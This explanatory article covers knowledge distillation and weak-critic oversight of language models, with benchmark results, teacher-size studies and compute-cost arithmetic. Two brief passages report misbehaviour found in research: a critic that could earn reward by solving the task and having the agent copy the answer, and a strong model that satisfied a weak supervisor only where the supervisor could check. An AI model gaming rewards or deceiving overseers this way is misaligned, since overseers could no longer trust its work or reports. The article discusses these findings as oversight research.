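Polezhaev and colleagues point out that on a short task the critic can solve by itself, its best strategy may be to work out the answer and tell the agent to copy it. A small critic could earn high rewards that way without learning to give advice.

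### Weak critics and stronger models

People may soon have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. A small critic that improves a larger model is relevant to this problem. Burns and colleagues studied a version in which a weak model had to supply the answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model only has to suggest what might be wrong, such as a skipped case in a proof.

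In the first experiment, which involved no training, the strong model answered, the weak one commented, and the strong one revised. Qwen3-1.7B, which by itself solves 40% of the problems from two years of AIME, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60. A 3.8B critic raised the 14B model Phi-4 from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

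To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers gave Phi-4 sixteen tries at each question and counted the questions it got right at least once. In two conditions, they used the same critique for all sixteen tries, choosing where possible one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, or one that had done the reverse.

| Phi-4, sixteen tries | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
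| No critique | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| A new critique for each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| A helpful critique, reused | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| A harmful critique, reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |

A harmful critique eliminated the whole gain on the science questions but left most of it on IFEval, which suggests that Phi-4 benefited there mainly from a second attempt. The study did not test revision without a critique, so this is hard to settle. Extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain, though. Phi-4 produces sixteen answers in eight tries with critiques, the same number as in sixteen tries without them, and the eight tries with critiques still scored higher on both tests (86.4 and 88.1).

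Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the critic. Their method, On-Policy Critique Distillation, scores tokens using a copy of the model that has seen the critique. Phi-4's average on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% with a 1.7B critic, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

This is somewhat encouraging for oversight. Finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than fixing it, and a supervisor who can only find flaws may still be useful. But the training data includes a critique only if the strong model's revised answer is correct, and checking that requires an answer key or an automatic test. Neither is available when a model is working beyond what its overseers can verify. Without this filter, the training data would also include misleading critiques, which noticeably hurt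 performance on the science questions.

One way around this would be to train critics on tasks with checkable answers, then use them on tasks without. Polezhaev and colleagues' results offer some support, since a critic trained on factual questions also helped with customer service, and a 4B critic improved a model hundreds of times its size. However, their critic was unreliable on web searches, and an overseer without an answer key could not have noticed.

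The models' mistakes in these experiments were also unintentional. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a strong model satisfied its weak supervisor on the questions the supervisor understood but stayed misaligned on the others. Their own tests would not reveal that kind of failure.

### When a larger teacher is worse

If a student model copies written solutions, the best size of teacher depends on the size of the student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long, reflective solutions from a reasoning model with short ones from an ordinary model, both with 32 billion parameters. They also compared solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

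| Qwen2.5 student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with up to 3B parameters did better when trained on short solutions, while larger students did better with long ones. The 32B student gained 13.7 points from the long solutions. The smallest student also learned more from the 3B teacher than from the 72B one, but the choice of teacher made almost no difference for the 3B student. Llama students showed much the same pattern. In this experiment, better teaching material widened the gap between small and large students because only the large ones could use it.

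How much a small model loses from long solutions may depend more on its knowledge than on its size. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics lost much less than a general 1.5B model did. The amount of practice probably matters too, since Xu and colleagues' 1.5B mathematics model improved greatly by copying 78,000 of DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, ten times as many as here. The 3B student also did better with a mix of long and short solutions than with either kind alone, scoring 45.9 when one solution in five was long.

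Larger teachers can also be worse during pre-training, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 10 to 300 billion tokens of text. Each then taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters, which trained on 50 billion tokens. The table shows how much the teacher improved the student's accuracy on 15 tests, relative to ordinary pre-training.

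| Teacher's own training | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion tokens | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 300 billion tokens | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

The largest teacher was the most useful when the teachers were lightly trained, but when they were heavily trained, the teacher of the student's own size was the most useful. Even a teacher smaller and less trained than the student helped a little, as long as the student gave more weight to the text than to the teacher.

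These gains are relative to a low baseline of about 40% accuracy, so the difference between +4.3% and +2.8% is roughly 0.6 percentage points. Lu and Liu also tried up to six weightings of teacher against text and report the best for each teacher. The exact order of the teachers could easily change in another run. The results do show that the benefit stops growing, since the 8B teacher became a much better model between 30 and 300 billion tokens but its student did not improve.

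In the Apple study *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that as a teacher improves, the student has more trouble matching its probabilities, and past some point the student gets worse, which they call the capacity gap. In their fitted formula, the point where this happens depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training, so a small teacher with a lot of training can also be too good for its student.

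They also found that the teacher's size affects the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher and a large one with equal losses are equally good. Lu and Liu saw the same on text like the training data, but not on other text or on the 15 tests, where smaller teachers with longer training did better than expected from their losses. Neither study supports choosing a teacher by parameter count alone. After pre-training, the choice also depends on whether the teacher has learned something the student hasn't.

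### What distillation costs

As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to read or write a token, and about 6N to train on one. In OPD, an 8B student writes each token and trains on it, which takes 64 billion operations. A 32B teacher only reads the token, which also takes 64 billion. The two models' shares are also almost equal in the compute figures Thinking Machines published for its replication of Qwen3. The table is in units of 10²⁰ operations.

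| Stage | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Copying 400,000 answers (60% on AIME'24) | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Then copying until about 70% | 34 | 15 |
| Or OPD until 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The claimed saving of 9 to 30 times depends on whether the teacher's answers already exist. If somebody has already published them, copying them takes only the student's compute, and OPD uses less compute by a factor of 15 / (0.84 + 0.82), or 9. If the teacher still has to generate them, the factor is (34 + 15) / (0.84 + 0.82), or about 30.

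The second row is an estimate. The teacher's share of OPD is too high because Thinking Machines counted a 32B teacher but used an 8B one. With the 8B teacher, the factor of 9 would be nearer 15.

OPD's saving in computation covers only the final improvement from 60% to 70%. Both routes start by copying 400,000 answers, and OPD depends on that stage to make the student capable of reasonable attempts. Including it reduces the saving to about 3.4 times with published answers and 4.4 times without them. That is still substantial, but the copying takes up nearly nine-tenths of the computation on the OPD route.

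In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, improving the student by reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation (OPD) took 1,800, about a tenth as many, and gave a better result. Neither figure includes the copying stage that came first or the training of the teachers.

Counting the teacher's training can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that training took 100,000 GPU hours, and each student saves 16,120 hours by learning from the teacher instead of by reinforcement learning. With only one student, the developer would use about 84,000 more hours than without the teacher. It would take seven students to save more hours than the teacher's training used. Alibaba distilled six smaller Qwen3 models from two large ones. But it also released the large ones as products, so it would have trained them anyway, and on that view even the first student saved compute.

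### When to train the small model directly

Busbridge and colleagues work this out for pre-training. Let F(N) be the number of operations a model of size N needs to read one token. With S for the student, T for the teacher and D for the number of tokens each trains on, the full cost of one distilled student is

3 · F(N_S) · D_S + F(N_T) · D_S + 3 · F(N_T) · D_T

The total compute includes training the student, scoring the student's text with the teacher, and training the teacher itself. A developer who already has the teacher can leave out the teacher's training, and one who has also stored its scores can leave out the scoring too.

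In this example, a 1B student trains on 100 billion tokens, a 7B teacher trained on 140 billion, and F(N) is roughly 2N. The last column shows how much text the student could have trained on directly with the same compute.

| What the developer pays for | Operations (10²⁰) | Direct training for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6 | 100 billion tokens |
| Plus the teacher's scoring | 20 | 333 billion |
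| Plus the teacher's training | 79 | 1.3 trillion |
| The same, with ten students sharing the teacher's training | 26 | 431 billion |

For a developer who wants one small model and has no teacher, training a teacher makes sense only if its scores would help the student more than thirteen times as much text would. According to the scaling law fitted by Busbridge and colleagues, when the budget has to cover the teacher's training and there is only one student, training the student directly gives a lower loss at every budget they considered.

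Distillation works better than training a student model directly if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a certain amount of computation or text. Beyond that threshold, direct training does as well or better. The threshold is higher for larger students.

With unlimited text, a distilled student does no better than one trained directly. The size term, A/N^α, remains in the scaling formula even with a teacher. Distillation can therefore help a model approach the limit set by its size with less training, but it doesn't change that limit.

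These results concern loss on web text for students that learned from a teacher's probabilities on existing text. They don't cover critiques, rankings or on-policy training. A student can also be far from its limit on a particular skill, such as competition mathematics, even when its overall loss is nearly as low as it can go, so feedback after pre-training can produce such large gains without contradicting the law.

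### What developers do

Leading developers use distillation widely, often for purposes other than making a model smaller. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) covers the published training recipes of recent open models and one from the coding company Cursor.

| Model | Teacher |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 3 | A large instruction-trained model |
| Smaller Qwen3 models | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B |
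| DeepSeek-V4 | Specialists in separate subjects |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists in separate subjects |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists |
| GLM-5 | An earlier version of itself |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | Itself, with a hint in the prompt |

Only Gemma 3, the Qwen3 models and apparently Gemma 4, judging by a similar description in its report, follow the original pattern of a large teacher and a smaller student. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same procedure for Alibaba's small models that handle images.

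Reinforcement learning in one subject tends to erode what a model learned in another, so developers train separate specialists for subjects such as mathematics and code, then use OPD to combine them in a single student. Hugging Face notes that these teachers are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. They are useful because of their extra training in their subjects, which agrees with the experiments in which a small teacher with the right training beat a larger one.

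Developers still need large models. DeepSeek uses specialist models to teach a student with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, so distillation there improves a large model instead of replacing it. At the small end, Google and Alibaba build a large model first and use it to train smaller ones, which take over some of its work.

Dependence on larger models is easy to overlook when a small model seems to improve by itself. Polezhaev and colleagues' 4B critic learned only from task outcomes, but it started as a Qwen3 model, and the original Qwen3-4B was trained with larger teachers, as were many of the student models in on-policy distillation (OPD) research. Experiments with such models can't show what small models could do if nobody had built large ones.

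Lu and Liu come closer to testing that, because they trained every model from scratch and none had more than 8 billion parameters. A 1.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens raised its 1.7B student from 40.1% to roughly 41.8%, so the student needed a better-trained model but not a larger one. The teacher scored 43.2%, however, so anyone who had it would have done better to use it than to distil it.
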